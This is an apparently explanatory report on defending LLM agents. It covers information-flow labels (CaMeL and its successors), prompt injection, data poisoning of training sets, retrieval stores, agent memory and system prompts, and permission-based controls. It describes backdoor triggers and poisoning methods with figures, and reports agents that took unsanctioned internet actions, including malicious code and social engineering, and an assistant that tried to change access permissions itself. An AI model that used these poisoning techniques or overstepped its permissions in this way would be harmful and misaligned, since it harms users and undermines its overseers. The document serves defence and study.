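Garby and colleagues found a different weakness in how CaMeL tracks labels. In the following program, which uses the same trick, a bank balance is secret and the first two variables are public:

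```
rich = True
small = True
if balance > 1000000: small = False
if small: rich = False
if rich: send_email("rich!")
```

If the balance is above a million, the third line changes `small` and CaMeL labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. Otherwise, no email goes out. Anyone waiting for the email learns whether the balance is above a million, although no value labelled secret left the system. Bob can't simply insert this program, because the planning model doesn't read his email. The weakness matters more if the user or the planning model may be hostile.

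LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, tracks labels through every step of a program. Garby and colleagues proved its main security properties and checked the proofs by computer. The proofs don't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. On the banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

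CaMeLoT examines every path through the planning model's program before the program runs. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and someone asks an agent to investigate an alert and then disconnect the computer. CaMeL may run a long investigation before it blocks the disconnection, whereas CaMeLoT finds the path that lacks approval at the start and has the planning model correct the program. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as that every open incident ticket must eventually be closed. It simplifies loops to make this analysis possible, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

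*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent's own model may be malicious. In the paper's system, TACIT, the agent writes programs in the language Scala, and secret data is kept in a special container. The compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects it if any operation on that data could write a file or contact a server. The paper reports no significant loss in task performance. The guarantee holds only if the compiler and TACIT's library are correct and any model that processes the secrets can't pass them on.

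Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because their next step often depends on what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planning model write a program with branches for different situations. With this design, larger commercial models retained up to 57% of their performance when given five attempts per task. A malicious web page can't add a branch, but it can mislead the model that reads the screen so that the program takes an existing branch the attacker prefers, which the paper calls "branch steering". Fixing the plan therefore protects Alice only to the extent that every branch in it is acceptable.

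*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes changes to CaMeL for use in companies, such as replacing Python with a simpler language that is easier to analyse. The evidence for CaMeL and its successors still comes from prototypes and benchmarks, not from products in daily use.

### Safe Url, caps and human approval

OpenAI has added a narrower control, Safe Url, to its products. Most attacks the company sees against ChatGPT try to get the assistant to send secret information from the conversation to a third party. OpenAI says safety training makes the model refuse most of them. For the rest, Safe Url is meant to detect when a web address would carry information the assistant learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way to continue.

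Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's browser, Atlas, and searches and page visits in its research tool, Deep Research. Small applications that ChatGPT builds run in an isolated environment that shows a consent prompt when it detects unexpected communication. This is good evidence that these protections are deployed, but it comes from OpenAI itself and includes no rates for missed leaks or false alarms.

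This kind of check is suited to attacks like EchoLeak, which put private text in a web address. It could be less effective if an attacker offered the agent 31 harmless-looking numbered pages and had it visit the one whose number matched the secret. Each address would exist before the conversation began, and only the choice of page would reveal the secret.

Fixed caps, such as the refund limit in OpenAI's example of a customer support worker, work without detecting deception, whether the worker is a person or a model. If the cap is $50 per customer, even a perfect lie costs the company no more than $50. Someone with 1,000 false accounts could still take $50,000, so the company also needs a daily limit on total refunds, such as $2,000. On a day with many real delivery problems, honest customers would then have to wait for a person to review their claims.

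Capping how much money an agent can move works well because losing a small amount does limited harm. A company can similarly cap the number of files an agent deletes in an hour or the number of people it emails. Caps are less useful for protecting secrets, since one short message may be enough to reveal a merger.

Human approval can cover actions that are too varied for a fixed rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it suits an email assistant fairly well, because the user expects the assistant to send something and may not mind checking it first. This takes little effort on a desktop, but checking a long email through a voice assistant is tedious. Approval works less well for computer commands, because most users don't understand them and an attacker can make a harmful command look ordinary.

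Email within the company needs approval too, even though no data would leave. Bob may want the assistant to ask Alice's colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. Because the message would really come from Alice's account, it would be more convincing than anything Bob could send himself.

Approval also fails if people stop reading the requests. Willison points out that even experts have bad days, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. CaMeL's labels could make the few remaining requests more informative. Instead of just asking "Send this email?", the software could add "The recipient's address comes from notes that Bob can edit", so that Alice knows what to check. The software must also send the request to the real Alice, since the impostor in the ServiceNow attack could approve his own changes.

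An attacker will often need several attempts to get past such limits. David C therefore recommends logging tool calls and investigating the ones that fail. A series of blocked emails to the same unknown address could reveal an attack before it succeeds.

### The hidden code in the meeting date

Bhatt and colleagues object that CaMeL wouldn't stop Bob from learning Project X's revenue through a meeting date. When Alice asks for a reply to Bob, a reasonable program reads his email, searches her mailbox for related items, has the quarantined model draft a reply, and sends it. Bob's hidden sentence only has to influence the search and then get the quarantined model to propose 7 May, neither of which adds a step to the program.

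Fixing the plan in advance isn't enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own designs for an email assistant, where a draft could carry secrets in invisible characters.

Bhatt and colleagues add that hidden codes can also defeat CaMeL's policies. This is true of a policy that looks for confidential content, since "7 May" doesn't look confidential. But a policy can use the labels instead. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one that blocks an email if any part of it derives from private data the recipient may not read. Suppose Alice and Bob may read his email, and Alice and Charlie may read the revenue figures. A draft that uses both gets the readers they have in common:

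$$\{\text{Alice}, \text{Bob}\} \cap \{\text{Alice}, \text{Charlie}\} = \{\text{Alice}\}$$

Bob isn't in the result, so the software blocks the draft. How the quarantined model expressed the figure doesn't matter, because the label depends only on what the model read. The objection therefore applies to CaMeL without policies, as in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, or with the wrong ones, but not to this case. The protection does require the interpreter to track every label correctly, and Garby and colleagues' example shows that CaMeL doesn't always do so.

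Exceptions to the policy can reopen the leak. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, an agent system that also uses labels and lost only a modest amount of performance on AgentDojo. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES has an optional exception for data with few possible values, such as yes or no, on the grounds that it can't carry much information. A day of the month also has few possible values, and it is all Bob needs. FIDES's developers left this exception off in their own tests.

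Blocking a finished draft is also inconvenient. If the search returned nine harmless items and the revenue figures, the whole draft is labelled for Alice alone, even if the model never used the figures. The participant rule from Bhatt and colleagues avoids this by leaving out the revenue figures before the model starts writing, so the model can use the other nine items to write a draft that can go to Bob.

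The participant rule is therefore the more practical defence against the email attack, although it leads to consent prompts or missing material. Both the participant rule and a strict label policy have trouble with Alice's private calendar, because they prevent the assistant from proposing a date.

The company could avoid this by taking the choice of date away from the model. Ordinary software could read Alice's calendar and insert her first free day into the draft, much as the map-reduce design limits what a model may return. Bob's hidden sentence would then not affect the date. He would learn when Alice is free, which she has decided to tell him. However, the assistant could no longer consider her remark in another email that she would rather not meet on a Friday.

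## Protecting stored data, training data and system prompts from tampering

Permission checks control who can read a document, but they don't verify that its contents are correct. Bob's guest account can open the project timetable, which Alice and Charlie also use. Suppose the account also lets him edit it. He moves a deadline from 3 June to 3 July, and when Charlie asks his assistant how long he has left, the answer is a month too long. Everyone was allowed to read the timetable, and the assistant accurately reported the date in it, but Bob could still mislead Charlie because he could edit a source that Charlie's assistant uses.

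In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data, stored documents or an agent's memory so that later outputs serve the attacker's aims. Changing the system prompt has a similar effect.

| Target | Who can change it | How long a change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes on a site that the developer collects; staff and contractors who supply examples for fine-tuning | As long as anyone uses the model or another model built from it | Retrain without the altered data, or go back to an earlier model |
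| Retrieval store | Employees and guests with editing rights; anyone who can write to an indexed mailbox | Until someone corrects both the document and the copy in the search index | Restore the earlier version and index it again |
| Agent memory | The agent, under the influence of whatever it reads | Across conversations, until someone deletes the entry | Delete the entry and anything the agent derived from it |
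| System prompt | The company's developers; an agent that can edit its own instructions | Every conversation until someone replaces it | Restore the approved version |

### Training data

In pretraining, developers train a model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web. Later stages, called post-training, turn the model into an assistant. Since anyone can publish a web page, an outsider can try to use the pretraining data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a certain piece of text, called the trigger, appears in its context.

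*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents for a large model as for a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes with other amounts of clean text, and ran each configuration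 three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (according to Anthropic, the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough.

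Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. If poisoning had required 0.1% of the tokens, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor. This finding is more relevant to Alice's company, which may fine-tune a model but is unlikely to pretrain one. It can't assume that a large training set will prevent one dishonest employee's examples from creating a backdoor.

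The 250 documents in the study made models produce gibberish, which is a nuisance. Anthropic considers it unclear whether so few documents could teach a model something more harmful, such as writing insecure code, or would be enough for models above 13 billion parameters. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get a developer to collect them, which Anthropic regards as the main obstacle. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could make that page longer instead of adding more documents.

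Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later training on clean data. They pretrained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make an agent download and run the attacker's program. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted a success if any try worked. On the largest agent, the attack succeeded for 10.5% of prompts when the trigger was a rare string and 92.7% when it was ordinary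 text that could occur naturally on a victim's computer.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training text, much more than the earlier team did, so their result doesn't show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked for 1.4% of prompts, though they tried this only once. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. We don't know whether it keeps rising in commercial models, which are far larger.

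These backdoors are hard to find by testing. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Testing each dataset separately may not reveal them either. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a case where poisoning only the example answers, or only the ratings that teach a model which answers people prefer, had little effect, but poisoning both produced a backdoor.

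A filter has to remove nearly all the poisoned data to be effective. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack and a filter removes 90% of them, the attacker needs to plant only 2,500. Hu and colleagues add that a filter has little to search for when the poison is written as ordinary prose. They consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before the commands run, using the kinds of limits that also contain prompt injection.

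NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) explains how outsiders get into training data. The US National Security Agency published this guidance in May 2025 jointly with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

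Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the domains behind them can expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the content that the list points to. According to the agencies, an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset this way for about $1,000, and in some cases for $60. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before the copy is made and have the change included before other editors notice. The agencies cite an estimate that this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

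The curator of a list can protect against the first trick by publishing a fingerprint of each page, so that developers can discard pages that have changed. Wikipedia could copy its pages in random order or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them. Text collected from the web at large has no approved original to check it against. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different sites, because an attacker would then have to poison them all. That works for widely known facts but would exclude a lot of useful text that appears on only one site.

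To counter false information, the agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This may help with false information, but it looks weak against backdoors, since Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data mixed in made little difference.

A company that buys a finished model can't do any of this itself, so the agencies advise it to ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. Such a certificate gives the developer a reason to check, but it doesn't cover poisoned data that nobody has found.

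### Documents that an assistant retrieves

Bob can poison a retrieval store with a plain false statement. Because it needs no hidden instructions, a filter for prompt injection has nothing to detect. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for success. The search has to retrieve Bob's text for his target question, and the text has to lead the model to the answer he wants, even if the model learned something different in training. Bob can meet both without access to the model.

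Suppose the assistant gives the model the five passages nearest to each question. Bob expects someone in the accounts department to ask where to pay Northgate, a supplier. He sends five short messages to a shared mailbox that the assistant searches, each closely matching that question and giving his own account number. The real number is in a long contract that is mostly about delivery terms, so the search may rank that passage sixth and leave it out. Adding a million genuine documents wouldn't weaken this attack much, because the search would still pass on only the five nearest passages.

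PoisonedRAG, an attack in the survey by Xu and colleagues, follows this principle. The attacker knows the question in advance and writes passages that the search will find and that lead the model to a chosen answer. Other attacks in the survey work for any question about a chosen subject, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the wording.

Researchers have put far more work into these attacks than into protecting the store. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers mainly about attacking it by planting material before the search, and four mainly about defending it at that stage. Many of the other defences check the passages found by the search for any that seem out of place, so they can miss a planted passage that is fluent and on topic.

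If the assistant names its source for each statement, an employee who doubts the account number can open Bob's message and see who sent it. For a shared document, the edit history will show who changed the number and when. But somebody has to become suspicious first. If the assistant searches a separate index, it will also keep finding the old text after someone corrects the document, until the software updates the index. By then, employees may have copied the false number into letters and reports that the assistant also searches.

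### Agent memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways in which an agent stores information. The agent may follow an instruction in a text to remember a fact, or an instruction in its system prompt to save whatever seems important. When a conversation gets too long, the software may have the model summarise it and store the summary. Some agents also turn a completed task into a procedure they can reuse.

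In the first case the agent stores exactly what the text instructs it to, while in the other three the model chooses what to keep. The software typically saves the entry without checking it. Agents also lack a reliable record of where an entry came from, so a claim from Bob's email can return weeks later as an established fact about Alice. In tests on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, an average of 50.46% of the attacks got the attacker's content into memory. Stored procedures are particularly dangerous because Hermes can revise them after use. It treats a run without errors as confirmation, so later versions may build on a step that Bob supplied.

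The most detailed figures come from *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether text hidden in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code could make an assistant store a false memory about its user. In 500 tests, the text contained false preferences or beliefs, such as a liking for a certain brand. Another 200 used memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as where it uploads files. The table shows how often the model stored the false memory when it could write to its own memory.

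| Model | Preferences and beliefs | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |

A stored memory does harm only if the software later retrieves it and the model acts on it. To test this, the researchers started new conversations without the original document. When the user asked about a related subject, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9% of cases for preferences and beliefs, depending on the model, and in 3.0 to 66.0% for agent actions. On unrelated subjects, it succeeded in at most 5% of cases. The 60 to 89% given for agent actions in the paper's abstract counts only cases where the software had already retrieved the false memory.

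Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. This shows that the problem exists in real products, but it doesn't show that 96% of all attacks would work, because they chose attacks that had already succeeded in the main tests.

The rates depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 did much better when the researchers presented documents and memory to it the way Claude's or Gemini's software does. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly points out that an older attack's reported success rate of over 95% came largely from idealised or controlled settings.

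Telling the model not to form memories from outside documents helps, but unevenly. A carefully optimised instruction of this kind cut the rate for false preferences from 99.8% to 1.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 95.0% to 6.2% for Kimi K2.6. When the attackers adapted their text to the instruction, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%, respectively.

Poisoned memory can mislead agents that are otherwise accurate. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents without defences got over 91% of tasks right when their memory was clean, but poisoned memory moved 55 to 67% of their answers towards the attacker's goal. Entries from tools or other agents did more damage than entries from the user, which suggests that tools and other agents are the sources that need the strictest checks.

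Memory is easier to repair than a trained model because most entries are readable text. Alice can read through them and delete any that are wrong. If the software has recorded the source of each entry, an administrator can delete all the entries from Bob's document at once. A summary that mixes Bob's claims with Alice's statements is harder to repair, because the administrator has to discard both or separate them by hand.

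### System prompts

The system prompt is the easiest of the four to protect because it is short, it changes rarely, and only a few people need to edit it. But an edit to it affects every user from the next conversation on, as the unapproved edits to Grok's prompt did. A company can store the approved text separately and have a program compare it with the live prompt every few minutes. If they differ, the program restores the approved version and alerts someone.

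That comparison is useless if the same person can change both copies. The agent shouldn't be able to change either. Ash, the agent that obeyed an impostor posing as Chris, could edit its own instructions, so anyone who manipulated it in one conversation could in principle have changed how it behaved in all later ones.

### Safeguards for a supplier's account number

Suppose Carol has moved from sales to purchasing, and the company keeps its suppliers' bank details in a list that the assistant searches. The most basic safeguard is to limit who can change the list. Everyone in accounts may read it, but perhaps only Carol and one colleague may edit it, and no agent may. A mailbox can't be restricted this way because it has to accept messages from strangers. But the company can have the assistant use only the supplier list to answer questions about payments. Bob's five messages would then stay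 in the mailbox, and the assistant wouldn't use them to find an account number.

The company should also record each item's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. The agencies recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. When Carol changes Northgate's account, the ledger keeps the old number and adds the new one with her name and the time. The agencies acknowledge that a company may sometimes have to delete old material, so keeping every entry isn't always possible.

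Software can detect changes to a file by computing its hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns "hello" into a string that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. If the hash of the supplier list no longer matches the recorded one, the list has changed. But an attacker who can replace both the list and the recorded hash can make them match again. A hash also can't reveal poisoned data that was already in the file when the hash was computed.

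A digital signature solves the problem of the replaced hash. Carol signs the list with a private key that only she has, and anyone can check the signature with her public key. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered list. The agencies want the original version of a dataset signed, and each later revision signed by the person who made it. Software should check the database's certificate before every training run. The agencies advise the company to abort the training and audit the whole database if the check fails. The training code needs the same protection, because signed data would not have prevented the code tampering that ByteDance accused its intern of.

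A second person can review changes before they take effect. The software might refuse a new account number until both Carol and Dana have signed it. One dishonest employee then can't change the number alone, although two working together still can. Review suits bank details and system prompts, where changes are few and short, but not the thousands of documents that a company adds to its files every week, which nobody can read carefully.

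The company can also quarantine new data before the assistant uses it, which gives software time to check the signature and look for anything unusual, and an employee time to call Northgate on a number already on file. A day's delay does little harm to a supplier list or a training set, but it would make an email assistant useless. New mail therefore has to be available immediately, labeled as external. The assistant could also hold back memory entries from outside documents until Alice approves them, but this would give her even more prompts to click through.

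When a false entry gets through, the company needs old versions to restore. Suppose someone changes Northgate's number on 3 March and accounts discovers it on 20 March. Restoring the whole list from 2 March would also undo 17 days of honest changes. With good provenance records, the company can reverse only the bad entry and then look for everything that used it, such as the search index, agents' memories and any model fine-tuned in the meantime, though it may not be able to recover the payments.

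The agencies also suggest using a system's performance to recognise poisoning. They write that a slow decline probably means the world has changed since training, while an abrupt change more likely points to an attack. This rule may help detect crude sabotage, but it would miss an insider who changes one record a month, and a backdoor like those of Hu and colleagues causes no decline until the trigger appears.

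### A valid signature on a false record

Carol can steal without breaking any of these technical protections, because updating bank details is her job. If she replaces Northgate's account number with an accomplice's and signs the change with her own key, the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the ledger shows who made the change and when. The assistant then gives the accomplice's number to anyone in accounts who asks.

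A signature proves that someone with the key supplied a record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the record is true. The agencies say that content credentials, which are signed information about where a picture or text came from, can't establish on their own whether the content is "true". A signature also doesn't prove that Carol herself used her key, because someone may have stolen it.

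The reviewer helps only if she checks the fact itself. If Dana checks only that the form is complete and Carol's signature is valid, she will approve the false number. Calling Northgate will reveal that it is false, but she should take the phone number from an old contract, because Carol could also have changed the one on the list.

After the theft, investigators can use the signature to trace the change to Carol and find every other record she has signed, and she will have trouble claiming that someone else made the change. This should deter most employees, but not someone hired under a false name who is ready to disappear.

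Some records, such as ratings, can't be checked against outside facts. Carol might rate a supplier as "reliable" because her cousin owns it, and the assistant would then recommend that supplier to her colleagues. The company could average several people's ratings, or have the assistant show who gave each one so that a colleague who knows about the cousin can ignore Carol's.

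## Whether security should be enforced outside the model

Access lists, refund caps and a phone call to Northgate all work without any judgement by the assistant. The argument for resting security on such measures, and not on the model, has four premises:

1. Attackers can put text or false claims in front of the model.
2. The model can't reliably recognise them.
3. To do serious harm, an attacker needs data or an action that passes through software outside the model.
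4. That software can apply rules that don't depend on wording.

If all four are true, the rules belong in that software. But each has exceptions, some of them important.

### Attackers, accidents and better models

Few people dispute that attackers can reach the model. A company could block Bob by letting the assistant read only the supplier list. But Carol can edit that list, and the assistant couldn't answer Alice's mail without reading it.

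Limits on an agent are useful even when there is no attacker. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. These included trying to add malicious code to a public software project and starting a social engineering campaign to get a maintainer's approval. The test environment let the agents do more than the testers intended, so they did all this without escaping it. Tighter limits on their internet access would have stopped them whatever their reasons.

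The claim that models can't recognise attacks is weaker than it was a year ago. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts only 2.0% of the time. A company might accept that risk for an assistant that can, at worst, put an email in the wrong folder. *AI agents are exposing a security gap* (RK, 2026) argues that the main risks would all persist with a better model, because they lie in "the plumbing, not the weights". That is true of excessive permissions and missing logs but overstated for prompt injection, which RK also lists, because better-trained models follow fewer planted instructions. But training can't teach a model to tell Dana's email from Bob's exact copy of it, so a company with valuable secrets still needs a safeguard besides training.

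### Harm in the answer itself

Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a contract, telling any AI system to describe the liability clause as standard. Alice asks her assistant whether the contract is safe to sign, the assistant says yes, and she signs. No confidential data leaves the company, and the assistant uses no tools. A permission check finds nothing wrong, because Alice is allowed to read the contract and the answer goes only to her.

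Flawed code is easier to contain. It does nothing until a computer runs it, so the company can test it first and restrict which files and servers it may reach. Limits on what Alice can do also still apply when she follows bad advice. If payments above $10,000 need two signatures, she can't make one alone, whether a fraudster or an assistant persuaded her to try. But a payment limit won't help if the assistant talks her out of hiring the best applicant for a job.

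In other cases, the user wants the harmful answer. A working method for breaking into a hospital's network is dangerous as soon as the attacker has the text, because he can use it from his own computer. Software can restrict who may use the model, as OpenAI does with Daybreak, but deciding whether to answer a particular question requires judging what the question means. A company therefore depends much more on the model's training here than when it protects Project X's revenue.

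### Permission checks and the filtering theorem

Ball and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion from the four-premise argument. They use their theorem about filters to argue that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement, and that filters outside the model can't make it safe. This seems to count against moving security out of the model.

However, the theorem is about filters that classify a prompt as harmful or harmless. An attacker defeats such a filter by making a harmful prompt look innocent. A permission check bases its decision on the recipients and the document, not on the prompt.

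Suppose Bob hides his request for the revenue figures in a time-lock puzzle that no fast filter can solve. The model solves it and requests document D2. The software sees that Bob isn't on D2's ACL and withholds the document, so the puzzle doesn't help him. This check works only if the software takes the recipients from the reply's address field and not from the signature in Bob's email.

An ACL can't detect a misleading contract summary, though, or a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients. Someone or something has to judge what these texts mean, and the theorem is a reason not to leave that to a filter that uses little compute. It doesn't show that the model will judge well either, since the model in the proof solves the puzzle and follows the harmful prompt.

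Ball and colleagues also criticise the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. This system would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, and could check the actions of more powerful agents. Bengio's team accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it checks. Ball and colleagues reply that a company with a trustworthy system that intelligent would have little reason to use the untrusted one. Permission checks avoid this problem because they need no intelligence. The program that looks for Bob's name on a list can stay the same when the company switches to a far more capable model.

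### Wrong permissions, forged tokens and inferred secrets

A rule that ignores wording can still grant or deny access wrongly. Bhatt and colleagues concede that ACLs may be incorrect and that companies have to find and fix the mistakes.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found such a mistake in a starter toolkit for AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. The toolkit's default permissions were so broad that an attacker who took over one agent could read the other agents' memories and run code through their interpreters. Unit 42 called this "Agent God Mode". After Unit 42 reported it, AWS added a security warning to its documentation, which helps only customers who read it. Still, an engineer can find this kind of mistake by reading the permissions, and once she has corrected them, an attacker can't get around them with clever wording.

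Authentication can fail too. BodySnatcher needed only a shared secret and an email address, but attackers have got past much stronger systems. After a user signs in, software usually issues a token, a signed piece of data that programs present to other services instead of a password. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. A permission check would have treated the attackers as the people named in the tokens. The NIST and CISA playbook covers how to protect signing keys, limit how long tokens last and revoke them after a theft.

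Permitted facts can also combine into a secret. Suppose Carol may not see anyone's salary, but she may see the average for any team of at least five people. A team of five averages $70,000. Charlie joins, and the average for the six rises to $72,000. If nobody else's pay has changed, Charlie earns

$$6 \times 72{,}000 - 5 \times 70{,}000 = 82{,}000$$

dollars. Both averages complied with the rule. Carol could have done this sum on paper, so the assistant hasn't given her any new rights, but it may find combinations that would never have occurred to her.

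*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), a request for comments from the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, raises this problem. It asks how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has aggregated, and whether the user is authorised to see the result, but offers no answer. Software could refuse to show Carol a second average if the two groups differ by only one person. But she might get the first figure from a colleague or an old report, and nobody can list every revealing combination in advance. A model could look for combinations missing from the list, but that defence would again be probabilistic.

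### How the proposed approaches differ

Bhatt and colleagues take the strictest position. They consider filters, training and isolation useful but insufficient, because none of them guarantees that data won't reach the wrong person, and they argue that only deterministic access control can do that reliably. Their argument is persuasive for a secret in a document with a correct access control list. But their paper is about confidentiality, and access control for documents does little to stop a manipulated assistant from deleting files or giving bad advice.

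Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes a rule for companies that build or use agents: "The model is never the control". The rule comes from guidance that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, wrote with three AWS specialists. A system prompt that tells the model to show users only what they are cleared to see will fail once somebody manipulates the model into ignoring it. Rittenhouse and Johnson want software to restrict each search to the user's permissions and filter the results before they enter the model's context.

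The most important part of their design is default-deny, meaning the software refuses every tool call unless a rule allows it. Suppose the rules let Alice's assistant add calendar entries and email her colleagues. If Bob tricks the model into trying to delete a file, the software refuses because no rule allows deletion. A list of forbidden actions would block the deletion only if someone had thought to include it. Programs such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent can apply these rules across a large company. Permitted actions can still be harmful, however. The rule that allows email to colleagues also allows a message that asks one of them to ignore a security alert.

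The rest of the guidance is less absolute than the slogan. It also uses probabilistic methods, though it doesn't rely on them for the most dangerous actions. Its filters for removing personal information from outputs can miss some. Low-impact actions may run unattended if a confidence score is high, but high-impact actions need human approval whatever the score. When an agent crosses a set threshold, software suspends it without waiting for a person. The company then revokes the agent's credentials, blocks its outgoing traffic, disables its tools and restricts its data.

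OpenAI gives more weight to training, which it says stops most of the attacks it knows of, and uses limits such as Safe Url for the rest. It advises developers to build the controls a human employee would need in the agent's position, which in practice is close to the SANS and AWS approach. The larger difference is that OpenAI can retrain its models, whereas a company that rents one has to do most of its work on the surrounding software. Training does help when the harm is in the answer itself, where permission checks don't apply.

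Others stress what agents do after passing the checks. Ryan McCurdy of the software company Liquibase told Global Security Mag that a compromised agent with legitimate credentials "may still be doing exactly what it has permission to do". He would apply the same controls to every change, whoever or whatever made it. Noelle Murata of Xcape recommends continuous monitoring and narrow tokens that expire quickly. AWS's *Agentic security* also recommends monitoring that adapts as agents change their behaviour, and promotes GuardDuty, an AWS product that does this. Neither McCurdy nor Murata offers data, but the objection is sound, because a compromised agent that stays within its permissions looks much like Carol.

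### Carol has permission

Carol breaks no access rule when she reads a sales contract to sell it to a competitor. The company can still limit how much she can access at once, make her actions easier to trace, require a second person for some of them, and look for unusual behaviour.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* explains how narrow access could work. It starts from a real test in which an assistant heard that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was near. Instead of filing a request for access, the assistant tried to change the permissions itself. In the proposed alternative, a hypothetical employee called Emily asks for access to a customer's dashboard:

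1. The software takes Emily's identity from her signed-in session.
2. It checks that she is assigned to that customer and may ask for viewing access.
3. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit, and she confirms.
4. The software records the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action, which is to submit a single request for viewing access.
5. The request system accepts a matching request once. If nobody uses the authority, it expires.

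The company could handle Carol's reading the same way, giving her access to the Northgate contract until Friday because she has to renew it. The software can't detect her motives, but it can check that someone assigned her the renewal. She could still copy this contract, but she could no longer have an assistant summarise forty of them in one afternoon. The method suits jobs with clear assignments, but a salesperson who compares customers all day would need so many grants of access that her manager might soon go back to opening whole folders.

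Logs that tie each action to a person help investigators after a theft. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords or run them under their own accounts, which makes it hard to tell who did what. With OAuth Token Exchange, the agent acts for Carol under its own identity, and the log records both names. The SANS and AWS guidance also recommends keeping every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter them. With those records, investigators can look for the malicious email that Carol claims misled her agent, and see what she typed.

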